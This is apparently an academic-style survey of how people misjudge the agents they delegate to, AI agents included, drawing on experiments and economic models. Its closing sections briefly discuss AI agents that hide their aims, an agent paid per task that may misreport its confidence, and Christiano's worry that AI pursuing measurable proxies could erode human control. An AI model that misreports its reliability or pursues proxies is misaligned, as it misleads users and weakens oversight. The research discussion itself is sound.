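The subjects whose choices did not follow a simple rule gained most from using choices. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80 percent chance of $40, but prefers a 20 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $30. Both chances of winning in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so under the standard theory her preference should stay the same. The economist Maurice Allais described reversals of this type in 1953. The experiment gave each subject four opportunities to show such a reversal, and three quarters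 of the subjects did so at least once.

The two agents did about equally well for subjects with no reversals. Each reversal lowered the success rate of the prompt-based agent by 4.1 points and that of the choice-based agent by 2.6, so the choice-based agent did about 7 points better for subjects with all four reversals. Ellis and Huang suggest that preferences with reversals have more parts to describe, whereas a choice reflects all the parts at once. The choice-based agent's advantage was smaller among people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI.

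The results were similar when the researchers replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, except that prompts written by GPT did no better than the subjects' own. GPT's success rate rose to 74 percent when it received the prompts Claude wrote, so the problem was the prompts GPT wrote.

An agent given both the choices and the prompt still has to decide which to follow when they conflict. In such cases, Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT 49 percent. Claude therefore gave more weight to the prompt, which was on average the less accurate source.

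### Picking the better agent

Before they saw the new questions, the subjects had to decide whether an agent acting for them should receive their earlier choices or the prompt they had written. They had not seen any decisions by either agent. After answering the new questions, still without feedback on the agents, they guessed how many of their answers each agent had predicted, and earned 25 cents for each correct guess.

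The agent with the choices did better for 46 percent of subjects, the agent with the prompt did better for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. Leaving out the ties, 56 percent of subjects had picked the better agent, not significantly more than the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. If they had all picked the agent with the choices, 62 percent would have been right.

Most did not knowingly pick the worse agent. Eighty-two percent chose an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, though some may have adjusted their guesses to justify a decision they had already made. Subjects who picked the agent guided by their prompt believed on average that it would do better, but the one guided by their choices did. Those who picked the agent guided by their choices were right on average that it would do better, but they greatly overestimated the difference.

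In Madarász's theory of projection, people assume that others know what they know. Such people might expect an agent to understand everything they meant by their prompt. This could explain why some subjects trusted their prompts too much, but not why others overestimated the advantage of their choices. Random errors in the subjects' guesses could explain both, since a subject who guesses too high for one agent is more likely to pick it.

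The subjects' poor record is also weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems. The two agents' predictions differed on only a quarter of the questions, or about three per subject, and the subject's answers to those questions determined which agent counted as better for her. She might have answered one of them differently on another day. Even a subject who knew which agent suited her better in general could therefore easily have been counted as wrong.

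She also had little reason to think hard about it. Her decision determined her bonus only if the researchers drew the set of lotteries it applied to, which had a one in four chance of happening. Even then, it mattered only if the two agents disagreed on the question drawn, so it changed the lottery she received about one time in sixteen.

### Instructions for a bargaining agent

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra studied people who all wanted the same thing, so differences in taste could not affect the results. Each participant wrote instructions for one agent to buy a used car and another to sell one. The seller could get \$18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could find a similar car for \$22,000, which left \$4,000 to divide. If the agents did not agree on a price, neither side gained anything. Participants earned more when their two agents gained more. They saw examples of good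 and bad instructions and could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting their own.

The agents' results varied widely, if anything more than when people bargained with each other directly. Bronevetsky (2026) reports in *Agentic Interactions*, a summary of a talk by Imas, that 73 percent of the variation depended on who had written the instructions. This should hardly have mattered if each agent simply pursued the goal it was given. The writers' measured characteristics, such as demographics and negotiating experience, explained about 17 percent of the variation, and the text of the instructions explained 63 percent. These shares overlap because a person's characteristics affect what she writes. Using better AI models made little difference.

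People who bargained directly most often split the money evenly. About 35 percent of their deals were even splits, compared with 14 percent of the agents' deals, according to *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated customers. In the same summary, women did worse than men when they sold in person but better when they sold through an agent. The agents did not know which users were women, so the difference must have come from the instructions.

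*Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency". Its results show that people differ in this ability, but they don't show whether people know how much of it they have. Finding that out would have required asking participants how well they expected their agents to do.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, and agents then traded on their behalf. In two of the market's four runs, Anthropic secretly gave about half of the participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got \$2.68 more as a seller and paid \$2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was \$12. Yet participants rated Opus's and Haiku's deals about equally fair, with scores of 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

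Twenty-eight people had the stronger model in one of these runs and the weaker one in the other. After seeing both sets of results, 17 preferred the stronger model's and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a split that could easily be due to chance. These preferences do not necessarily mean that people misjudged their agents. The agents bought and sold different things in each run, and someone might reasonably prefer getting a book she wanted to getting a few dollars more for an old lamp. But such differences also make it hard for users to notice that their agent gets poor prices.

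Instructions mattered much less in this market than in the car negotiations. Participants who told their agents to bargain hard did not get significantly better prices, after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices they had set. In the car experiment, people wrote a whole strategy and their agents negotiated only over price. Anthropic's employees only answered Claude's interview questions about their wishes and preferred style, which may have left less room for differences in skill.

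Users may also prefer one form of help to another for reasons unrelated to how well it works. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play three trading games in groups of three. The same AI model served as an advisor that proposed trades in one game, a coach that commented on the player's own proposals in another, and a delegate that could trade for the player in the third. Only the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains, but 44 percent of players liked the advisor best and only 19 percent the delegate. Players often changed or ignored the advisor's proposals, which were better on average than their own.

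These players had tried all three forms of help, so their preference was not due to inexperience. They may have valued control. The delegate also benefited the group more clearly than the player who used it. We cannot count the players' preference as a mistake without asking them which form they thought would earn them the most. Ellis and Huang avoided this problem by asking for beliefs as well as decisions.

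### Misspecified or short of feedback

Ellis and Huang's subjects were wrong about their agents, but their beliefs were misspecified in the strict sense only if they ruled out the truth. Each subject gave only one number per agent, so we know her best guess but not what else she thought possible. She may have thought the truth possible, like the principal who gave her agent's true bias a probability of one tenth and would have learned it from a few of his decisions.

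The subjects had no decisions to learn from, so lack of feedback is enough to explain their errors. Users outside the laboratory often lack the same evidence. To find out whether an agent chooses as she would, a user has to make the choice herself, which is the work she delegated. The outcome is a poor substitute, because the lottery she wanted may still lose.

Large differences remained even though Imas and colleagues' participants got feedback. But a user learns from a trial negotiation only how her current instructions perform, not how much better other instructions would do. Some participants may also have stopped testing early. The results therefore do not show that any participant had ruled out the truth.

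A longer version of Ellis and Huang's experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Before receiving any feedback, subjects would divide 100 points among the possible success rates of each agent to show which rates they considered likely and which they ruled out. They would then answer several rounds of new questions. One group would learn nothing about the agents, a second would see only what the agents' lotteries paid, and a third would see each agent's choice next to their own. After every round, subjects would divide their points again and pick an agent.

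Suppose an agent given a subject's prompt matches 70 percent of her choices. A few rounds of feedback would probably correct a subject who expects 90 percent but considers 70 possible. A subject who considers only 90 and 95 percent possible would become surer of 90, and would have to explain the mismatches some other way, perhaps as her own careless answers.

If the subjects only lacked feedback, the third group's beliefs should approach the true rates and its members should increasingly pick the better agent. If they had ruled out the truth, their beliefs should settle somewhere else. Some people might learn slowly, so the experiment would have to run long enough to show whether their beliefs had settled or were still moving towards the truth.

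Subjects who saw a running count of matches might correct their estimates without giving up the assumption behind them, so the last round should use a different task, such as choosing insurance, with a new prompt. A subject who had blamed the mismatches on her own carelessness would again expect the agent to understand her almost perfectly, while one who had learned that her prompts leave things out would expect less.

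The number of questions matters too. When the two agents disagreed in the original experiment, the one with the choices was right about 57 percent of the time. For a subject with an advantage of that size, it would take about 140 disagreements, or more than 500 ordinary questions, to identify the better agent by a simple count with 95 percent reliability. If one agent were right in three quarters of the disagreements, nine disagreements would be enough. Researchers could therefore save a lot of time by selecting questions on which the agents disagree, as long as they told the subjects about the selection.

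## When feedback corrects the error

Ellis and Huang's subjects may have misjudged their AI agents only because they never saw the agents choose. Other principals had plenty of results to learn from but stayed wrong or became more wrong. The table compares the six cases.

| Principal | What she misjudges | What she observes | Can these data separate the explanations? | What happens to the error |
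|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident manager | her own ability, and then her teammate's | total output | not at the share of work she settles on, but a different share would | grows as she takes work back |
| Seller | what buyers are willing to pay | nothing before she sets her prices | her sales could | stays the same |
| Evaluator of experts | what the expert could have known | his successes and failures | not if she projects fully and he is skilled | grows until she is certain he is unskilled |
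| Client of an adviser | his motives, or a chatbot's impartiality | the advice, and sometimes how things turn out | share prices can, but a chatbot's answers alone may not | lasts among small investors, can grow among chatbot users |
| User who judges AI by what is hard for people | which tasks it does well | results of the tasks she gives it | yes, if she gives it both kinds and counts them separately | lasts in theory, shrank in an experiment |
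| User who instructs an AI agent | how well it understands her | at most how its choices turn out | only if she makes the same choices herself | unknown |

The manager and the chatbot user add to their errors by acting on them, but the seller is better off than she appears in the table. She expects half of her customers to buy the full version of her program, so if none did, she would see from her first sales figures that something was wrong.

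### What an audit can reveal

The principal with many branches was certain that her agent had no bias, so his average budget of 12 convinced her that the average branch needed 12, when it needed 10. Now suppose that she audits a randomly chosen share q of his branches and learns what each of their budgets should have been. With θ as the true average and b as his bias, the misfit of a belief m about the average is

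K(m) = (1 − q)(θ + b − m)²/4 + q(θ − m)²/2 + qb²/2

The first term comes from the branches she does not audit and the second from the right budgets in those she does. An audited branch counts twice as much because the right budgets vary less than the agent's decisions, which also contain his random errors. The third term is his overspending in the audited branches, which no belief about the average can explain. The misfit is smallest when her error about the average is

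m − θ = b(1 − q)/(1 + q)

With a bias of 0.3, for example, the error is 0.3 without audits, 0.1 if she audits half the branches, and zero if she audits them all. The next table uses the original bias of 2.

| Share of branches audited | Her error about the average | Her loss when she sets the budget | Her loss when he sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| A tenth | 1.64 | 3.68 | 5 |
| Half | 0.67 | 1.44 | 5 |
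| All | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The audits improve the budgets she sets herself, but they do not change her opinion of the agent. She sees that he overspent by 2 on average in the audited branches. Since she has ruled out a bias, she attributes this to the random errors she knows he makes. Over 25 audits, those errors should average between −0.4 and 0.4 with 95 percent probability. She considers the average of 2 an extraordinary coincidence and continues to delegate, even when she could do much better by deciding alone.

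A very small doubt is enough to change this. Suppose the true bias is 2 and she gives that value one chance in a million. A typical audit multiplies the odds in its favour by about 7.4, so after seven audits she thinks it more likely than not, and after ten she is almost sure. If the true bias were 0.3, with the same initial probability, she would need about 300 audits to think it more likely than not. Any probability above zero on the true bias is therefore enough eventually.

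But a principal who is certain of her agent sees no reason to check him. She would use an audit only to learn what the branches need, and she becomes less interested in doing so as she grows surer of the average. A company that wants such audits may have to require them.

### How it would have gone otherwise

An audit shows what the right decision was. To find out whether delegating is worthwhile, the principal also needs to know how well she would have done without the agent, which she rarely observes.

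In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether software developers could judge this for themselves. In early 2025, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

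The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 percent. After the trial, they thought it had shortened them by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Outside experts had also predicted shorter tasks, with economists expecting a reduction of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown no longer applies. Still, the developers learned strikingly little from their own results, even though they did about half of their tasks without AI and recorded how long each one took. Each developer had only about eight tasks with AI and eight without, and some took minutes while others took hours, so the averages varied too much to reveal a difference of 19 percent. The researchers could measure it only by pooling everyone's tasks and adjusting for their expected difficulty, and even then the true figure could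 have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. A developer who always uses AI at work has no tasks without it to compare.

The developers' beliefs then made it harder to repeat the measurement, because those most convinced that AI helped them were the least willing to provide data on how much. METR (2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the first group and 4 percent less for the second, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from \$150 to \$50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI.

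Surveys do not require anyone to give up AI, but they rely on people's guesses about how they would have done without it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but median answers about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. The answers may differ partly because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have done. If someone uses AI to build a chart in ten minutes that would otherwise take a day, she has saved a day only if she would have built it without AI.

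METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects that they lowered their estimates because they remembered the 2025 trial, though they may also do different work from the other groups. Seven respondents said in at least two answers that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could look at the published work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

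Comparing two AI models is easier, since nobody has to work without one. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. AI tools have improved so much that a developer who wrongly believed in early 2025 that AI was saving her time may well be correct today, without having learned anything from her own results.

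### Data that go unnoticed

A principal may have the data to correct her error but not use them. Suppose the audit reports list both the right budgets and the agent's. The principal only wants to know what the branches need, so she copies down the right budgets and ignores his. She thinks the differences between the two are random, so she never works out that they average 2.

Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, study a person who notices only what is useful according to her model. To isolate the effect of attention, they assume that she can see how every option would have turned out, including the ones she did not choose, and can look up past results whenever she wants. She gives up her model if the data she has noticed are far less likely under it than under the true one.

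The main example is a patient who takes a useless cold medicine. She is convinced that she rarely recovers quickly without it but is unsure how well it works, so she tracks her recovery only when she takes it. Since colds go away by themselves, she often recovers quickly and concludes that the medicine works. Her mistake is about untreated colds, which she sees no need to track. If she had been unsure about those too, she would have tracked both and learned that the medicine is useless.

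The user who judges AI by what is hard for people could stay mistaken in the same way. She thinks she only needs to know its total number of successes, so she sees no reason to count successes on easy and hard tasks separately, which would let her discover her mistake.

People sometimes discover an error by accident, because it affects something they watch for another reason. A shopkeeper who is wrong about how much she sells at her current price will notice when she adds up her profits. If she is wrong about how much she would sell at a different price, her accounts will not show it, even if this mistake costs her more. A large error can also last longer than a small one, because someone who slightly underestimates the importance of something may still keep checking it, while someone who thinks it hardly matters stops looking.

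Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues point out that people are less likely to discover their errors by accident when they delegate decisions to other people or to algorithms. A person who does the work herself may notice something that does not fit her beliefs. If she asks others to answer only the questions she considers important, she may never learn that they were the wrong questions.

Their theory assumes that she gives the truth zero probability. If she had even the slightest doubt about her beliefs, she would keep track of everything that might matter, since attention takes no effort in the model. In reality it does, so people may overlook important data even if they think there is a small chance that the data matter.

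### Eighteen years of seaweed

In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) tested this idea with seaweed farmers in Indonesia. The farmers cut up raw seaweed from their last harvest, tie the pieces to lines in shallow water, and harvest them about five weeks later. The typical farmer had done this for about 18 years, with many harvests a year.

Almost all of the 489 farmers surveyed could say how far apart they placed their lines, but 86 percent did not know how large their pieces were, and 87 percent would not guess what size was best. The pieces on a single plot usually varied by about a third of their average weight, so the farmers were in effect testing different sizes every season.

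The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers, with about 300 pieces on each. In one version, they sorted the farmer's own pieces into small, medium and large. Using only the best size would have raised the median farmer's income by an estimated 7 percent compared with his average size, and by 23 percent compared with his worst. In the other, they tested a wider range of weights, and the median gain from switching to the best one was 38 percent. These estimates assume that seaweed prices stay the same. By contrast, the farmers had paid attention to the distance between pieces, and most had already found the better of the two distances tested.

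The farmers helped to plant, weigh and harvest the seaweed in the trials, so they had seen all the results. Afterwards they did not significantly change the size of their pieces. The researchers then gave each of them a simple table of the returns from his own plot, with the best size highlighted. The average piece had weighed 105 grams at the start. Two months after receiving the tables, the farmers were using pieces about 7 grams heavier, relative to a comparison group.

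The effect of the table was measured somewhat imprecisely, and on its own it was at best weakly significant. The change in farmers' behaviour after they received the table was clearer. The table also told them which size was best, so some may just have followed advice. But only about a tenth had said at the start that they would change their methods because the government or a charity recommended it, while about 40 percent had said they would because of results from other plots.

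In Hanna and colleagues' model, a farmer initially thinks the size of the pieces might matter, but he may consider it too unlikely to be worth the effort of tracking. The model explains how someone can keep making a mistake without having ruled out the truth. It also implies that his losses can be many times larger than the effort he saves. For the principal with the branches, the equivalent of the farmers' table would be a report showing the agent's budget minus the right one, averaged across all audited branches.

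### When the wrong model wins

So far, the principal has never compared her model with another one. Esponda and Pouzo place the question of which wrong models survive such comparisons in a new strand of research. Even with a lot of data, the comparisons do not always favor the correct model.

Ba shows in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* that a wrong model can survive against many rivals, including the correct one, even with unlimited data. Its chances of surviving depend on how accurately it predicts the results people get once their behaviour has settled, and on how firmly they already expect those results. A simple wrong model can be harder to displace than a complicated correct one if the people using it hold firm beliefs.

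The principal with the branches shows how this can happen. After seeing 98 of the agent's decisions and no audits, she is nearly certain that the average branch needs about 12. A consultant suggests that the average is about 10, give or take 1, and that the agent may have a bias, probably between −1 and 1, so his model leaves room for the truth. She tests both models on new decisions, which again average 12. Her model predicted this almost exactly, while his allowed anything from about 7 to 13. The new decisions therefore favour her wrong model by about 26 to 1. More decisions would not change this ratio much, because the consultant's model soon predicts them as well as hers does.

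She could make the test fairer by going back to her original estimate of 10 and judging both models on all the decisions. The evidence would then favour the consultant's model, but by less than 2 to 1, however many decisions she had. If she had started 99 percent sure of her own model, she would still be 98 percent sure. A few audits would settle the matter, because only the consultant's model can explain why the agent overspends by 2 on average.

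People may also choose a model because those who use it are successful. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, study a population in which each generation learns from the results of the previous one, and models that lead to higher payoffs become more common. They then introduce a few people whose model allows for more possibilities than everyone else's. If this broader model fits the data better but leads to worse decisions, it dies out.

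In one of their examples, people choose an effort level of 3, 4 or 5. They pay tax of one sixth on income up to a threshold of 5.33, and eleven twelfths on anything above it. The best choice is 4, which gives an average payoff of 2.80 after tax and the cost of effort. But everyone thinks the tax rate is the same at every income, so they choose 5 and get 2.60. A few people then realise that the rate might rise with income. All their data come from people who chose 5, whose incomes are close to the threshold, where the rate jumps. They conclude that the rate rises steeply everywhere, so they choose 3 and get only 2.50, even though their new model is closer to the truth.

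The same can happen to the monopolist who could charge either 2 or 10 and should always charge 2. Suppose a population of such sellers charges 10 in one case out of 36. Their model's main error is then to underestimate sales at 2. Sellers who consider slightly more possibilities therefore raise their estimate of demand in general, which makes 10 look better. They then earn 20 instead of 68, and their model disappears. If sellers charged 10 in slightly more than 3 percent of cases, the main error would be to overestimate sales at 10. The broader model would then lead sellers to charge 2, and it would spread.

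Fudenberg and Lanzani also prove that behaviour can persist however the model is broadened, if the original model already fits the resulting data perfectly. This applies to the overconfident manager once her belief about her teammate has settled. A broader model explains her results no better, so it gives her no reason to change how much she delegates.

Diversity makes such errors less likely to last. People who share a model but have different preferences may make different choices, and they learn more from the results than if everyone did the same thing. Those who adopt a broader model can also help the others by trying something new, even if they gain nothing themselves. For instance, an overconfident manager might learn from a colleague who delegates more, provided she sees the colleague's results and is willing, given her own model, to act on them.

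### Paying for a better model

Many people suspect that their model is not quite right and could pay to improve it, but to decide whether it is worth the money, they would have to know what they would learn. Eilat and Eliaz (2025), in *Rational Misspecification*, propose a way to find the most such a person would pay. She considers every model consistent with what she already knows and works out how much she would lose under each by sticking to her current plan. The largest of these losses is the limit, and if better information costs more than that, it makes sense for her to keep her misspecified model.

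In their example, a buyer makes an offer for an item whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The owner accepts any price at least as high as the quality. Suppose the item is worth 1.6 times its quality to the buyer. She knows the range of qualities and the range of prices that owners ask, but does not realise that better items cost more. She therefore expects any item she gets to be worth 0.8 on average, and offers 0.4. Only owners of items with a quality below 0.4 accept, and these items are worth 0.32 to her on average. She buys in 40 percent of cases and loses an average of 0.08 each time, or 0.032 per offer, so she would do better to offer nothing.

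Now she can buy data that show the asking prices separately for the better and the worse half of the items. She would pay at most 0.04 per offer for these data by Eilat and Eliaz's method. The data would lead her to lower her offer to 0.2, which would reduce her average loss to 0.008, so they are actually worth 0.024 to her. At a price of 0.03 she might pay too much, and at 0.05 she would refuse. In some other settings, she would pay nothing for such data.

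Under this method, the amount the principal with the branches would pay to learn the true average depends on how large a bias she thinks the agent could have. Suppose she believes that the average branch needs 12 but accepts that the agent could have a bias of up to 2 in either direction. The true average could be anywhere from 10 to 14. By choosing 12, she could lose up to 4 more per branch than necessary, so she would pay up to 4 per branch to learn the true average. If she is certain that he has no bias, she would pay nothing.

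### What each kind of feedback can correct

The list starts with the kind of feedback that corrects least.

- The agent's decisions or answers alone can expose a wrong view of him only if it predicts a different pattern, such as fewer decisions at a cap. They cannot show that he always asks for 2 too much if the principal does not know what the right amount is.
- Total results can reveal an error that makes them better or worse than she expects. They will not reveal two errors that cancel out, such as expecting too much of an AI on easy tasks and too little on hard ones.
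- Results for each kind of task, or for each agent, can reveal errors that cancel out in the total.
- The right answers in a random sample of cases improve her view of the world even if she is certain about the agent. They also correct her view of the agent if she considers the truth about him possible.
- Results with and without the agent, or with different amounts of delegation, show whether delegating pays. Chance should decide which tasks she delegates, and there must be enough of them.
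- A summary of the right comparison, prepared by someone else, can reach a principal who had the data but saw no reason to look.

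## Which predictions carry over to people who delegate to AI

AI researchers have borrowed from the economics of agency for years. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the goals people give an AI system to contracts that leave things out, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies principal-agent theory to AI agents that hide their aims. Researchers disagree about how far economists' results apply to AI.

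### A dispute about agency theory

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people want, and that people could gradually lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) objected that this did not fit the research on agency. He pointed out that economists usually assume a perfectly rational agent, and still find that the agent gains only modest "agency rents", the extra income an agent gets because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen, who would not obviously be worse off with more capable advisers.

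But most of these models assume that the principal is perfectly rational too. Such a principal cannot lose on average by delegating, because she would refuse any arrangement that left her worse off than deciding alone. The outcome that worries Christiano therefore cannot occur in these models. A principal with wrong beliefs can lose on average. In Holmström's model, one who fully trusts a strongly biased agent does worse than if she decided alone.

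Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, looked for models with a principal less rational than her agent and found only two. The 2017 model of a seller who is slightly wrong about her buyers is arguably a third. They also warn that small changes in the assumptions change results in this field a lot. Economists told them that little could be learned from modelling a principal who overlooks something her agent can do, because the outcome follows almost directly from what she overlooks. Hanson replied in the comments that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow directly, and that people who think such oversights matter should build the models.

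Another objection, which Armstrong raises in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, is that Hanson's case depends on institutions or rivals to keep agents in check, and these may not work against a very powerful AI.

The models of principals with misspecified beliefs supply some of what Carlier and Davidson could not find. They show how a principal can end up worse off than if she had never delegated, though they do not settle whether AI is dangerous. Each model depends on a particular mistake, so its prediction carries over to AI users only if they make that mistake in similar conditions.

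### Five predictions

| Prediction | What it requires | Among AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal after disappointment | she overrates her own contribution and sees only the joint result | first step observed, spiral plausible but untested |
| Large losses from small errors | someone is almost indifferent between two very different choices | unlikely in the seller's form, plausible in another |
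| Credulity | she thinks the advice does not depend on the adviser's aims or on her own opinion | observed in short experiments |
| Lasting over-use or under-use | she judges all tasks on one scale, or no longer sees results | over-use observed for 60 decisions, longer periods untested |
| Cycling | each choice makes the other look better, and the agent stays the same | unlikely |

Herold and colleagues found that people turn away from an AI after poor results, but a spiral like the overconfident manager's would need more than that. Suppose that an AI's success rate equals its skill, 0.95, multiplied by the clarity of the user's instructions. The user is certain that her instructions have a clarity of 0.9, but it is only 0.7. She expects a success rate of 86 percent, gets 67 percent, and concludes that the AI's skill is 0.74.

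If she succeeds 75 percent of the time on her own, she stops using the AI, which is the right decision given how unclear her instructions are. The AI would succeed 81 percent of the time if she raised the clarity of her instructions to 0.85, but she sees no reason to do so. Her results would keep getting worse if she also put less effort into instructions for an AI she thought was weak.

The seller lost half her profit over an error of 1 because her prices had left buyers indifferent between two products. An ordinary user doesn't set prices for an AI, so this is unlikely to happen to her, but a small error can still change her own decisions. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to give tasks to an AI and how carefully to check the results. In the basic model, her best choice is to delegate either all tasks of a given kind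 or none, so a slight change in her beliefs can switch her from one to the other.

In their main example, the worker succeeds at 75 percent of tasks and the AI at 65 percent. A success is worth 14 more than a failure to her, and 26 more to her employer. If she cannot spot the AI's errors, she should use it only if doing a task herself takes time and effort worth more than 1.4 to her. Suppose that time and effort is worth 1, but she thinks the AI succeeds 70 percent of the time. She then delegates every task. Her error of 5 percentage points lowers her payoff by 0.4 per task and lowers the payoff of her employer, who bears 30 percent of the burden of her time and effort, by 2.3. A small error in a user's beliefs can therefore do a lot of damage when someone else bears most of the consequences.

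The prediction about credulity has the strongest evidence, which comes from Cheng and colleagues' experiments with approving chatbots. Those conversations were short, though, and the only evidence of what happens over months comes from individual cases.

Over-use can persist despite some feedback, as it did for a minority of the participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment. Under-use might last longer, because a user who has stopped using an AI gets no more results from it. But colleagues and news about better models may persuade her to try again.

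People may also delegate too little because they like making decisions themselves. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ran two experiments with real payoffs, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants underused both an AI and a human agent, even when told that the agents performed better, and they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person. If a preference for control explains the underuse, more accurate beliefs about AI will not make people delegate much more. But some participants may still have thought that they were better than the agents. Asking people how well they expect each option to do, as Ellis and Huang did, helps to separate the two explanations.

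Cycling is the least likely of the five predictions to carry over. The monopolist kept switching between two prices in an unchanging market because each price made the other look better. A user who gives up on an AI learns nothing more about it, so her own experience will not bring her back. A new version might bring her back and then disappoint her again, which would look like a cycle, but the cause would be a change in the agent. A user who alternated between two assistants would come closer to the theory, but she would have to keep switching for longer than either model is likely to stay in use.

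### How AI agents differ from human ones

Developers replace their models every few months, so a user's experience goes out of date quickly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures how often models guess when they should admit they do not know, using a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not answer correctly. Rates differ widely among leading models. The lowest in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. About a year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 percent, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*.

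Suppose each of these models answers 60 of a user's 100 questions correctly. The table shows what happens to the other 40.

| Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Questions it declines | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 35 | 5 | 37% |
| 51% | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| 4% | 2 | 38 | 3% |

Someone who learned to distrust Gemini 3 Pro would check Gemini 4 Argon's answers far more than necessary, while someone used to Gemini 4 Argon would check GPT-6 Astra's too little. Newer models don't necessarily guess less. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than Gemini 3 Pro, but Artificial Analysis put its guessing rate at 92 percent.

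A user who treats all versions of an AI as one agent makes a misspecified inference. Suppose she has seen the old version guess on 88 of 100 questions it could not answer correctly, and the new version guess on 1 of 20. If she assumes the rate never changes, her best-fitting estimate is 74 percent, which is far too high for the version she is using now.

A user also shares her agent with its provider, which has its own aims, such as revenue, and adds instructions she may never see. If her results get worse, she may not be able to tell whether the cause is the model, the provider's instructions or her own wording. Users' mistakes can also shape the agent, because developers train models partly on users' ratings. If users mistake confidence for ability and rate confident answers higher, training on those ratings will make the model sound more confident. A human assistant may also flatter his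 manager by adapting to her mistakes, but a model can spread the mistakes of many users to everyone who uses it.

In other ways, an AI agent is easier to judge than a human one. Users with similar tasks can pool their results. It takes about 80 tasks to tell a success rate of 66 percent from one of 78 percent with reasonable confidence. A user with one suitable task a week would need a year and a half, and the model would probably be gone by then, but 80 such users could find out in a week. A user can also give an AI the same task many times at little cost to see how much its answers vary. But repetition does not remove a consistent bias. If the agent who always overspent by 2 had been an AI, asking it ten times would have produced ten budgets that were each too high by about 2.

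### Agents that respond to being misjudged

*Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025) studies an employee who, unlike the agents in most of the models so far, changes his behaviour because his evaluator is wrong about him. She is certain about his talent but mistaken, and she learns from his results how productive his effort is. She also decides how closely to assess his work. Closer assessment makes his results a better guide to his talent, so he has more reason to work hard and impress future employers.

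In an invented version of their model, the agent's average result is his talent plus h × p, where h is how closely the evaluator assesses him, from 0 to 1, and p is the productivity of his effort. The true p is 1. The evaluator's best choice of h is half her estimate of p, so she would choose 0.5 if her estimate were correct. The table shows where her estimate settles if it starts at the true value.

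| Her error about his talent | Her estimate of p if h stays at 0.5 | Her estimate of p if she adjusts h | Final h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low by 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 0.59 |
| Too high by 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Too high by 0.13 | 0.74 | the lowest value she considers possible | half of that value |

If she overrates his talent, his results disappoint her and she concludes that his effort achieves little. She then assesses him less closely, so he works less, and she lowers her estimate of p further to explain his results. Once her error passes a threshold between 0.10 and 0.13, this process no longer settles at a moderate level. If she underrates his talent, she assesses him more closely, which reduces her error about his effort. Echenique and Li therefore recommend closer assessment. A rule that kept h at 0.5 would prevent the collapse in the last row.

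An AI system has no career to protect, so career concerns will not make it work harder. Its developer might put more work into tasks that customers test carefully, which would have a similar effect, but this is untested.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies similar ideas directly to AI. In its model, an agent earns a fee each time the user gives it a task. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports either high or low confidence. The user does not know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she sees how it performs only if she delegates.

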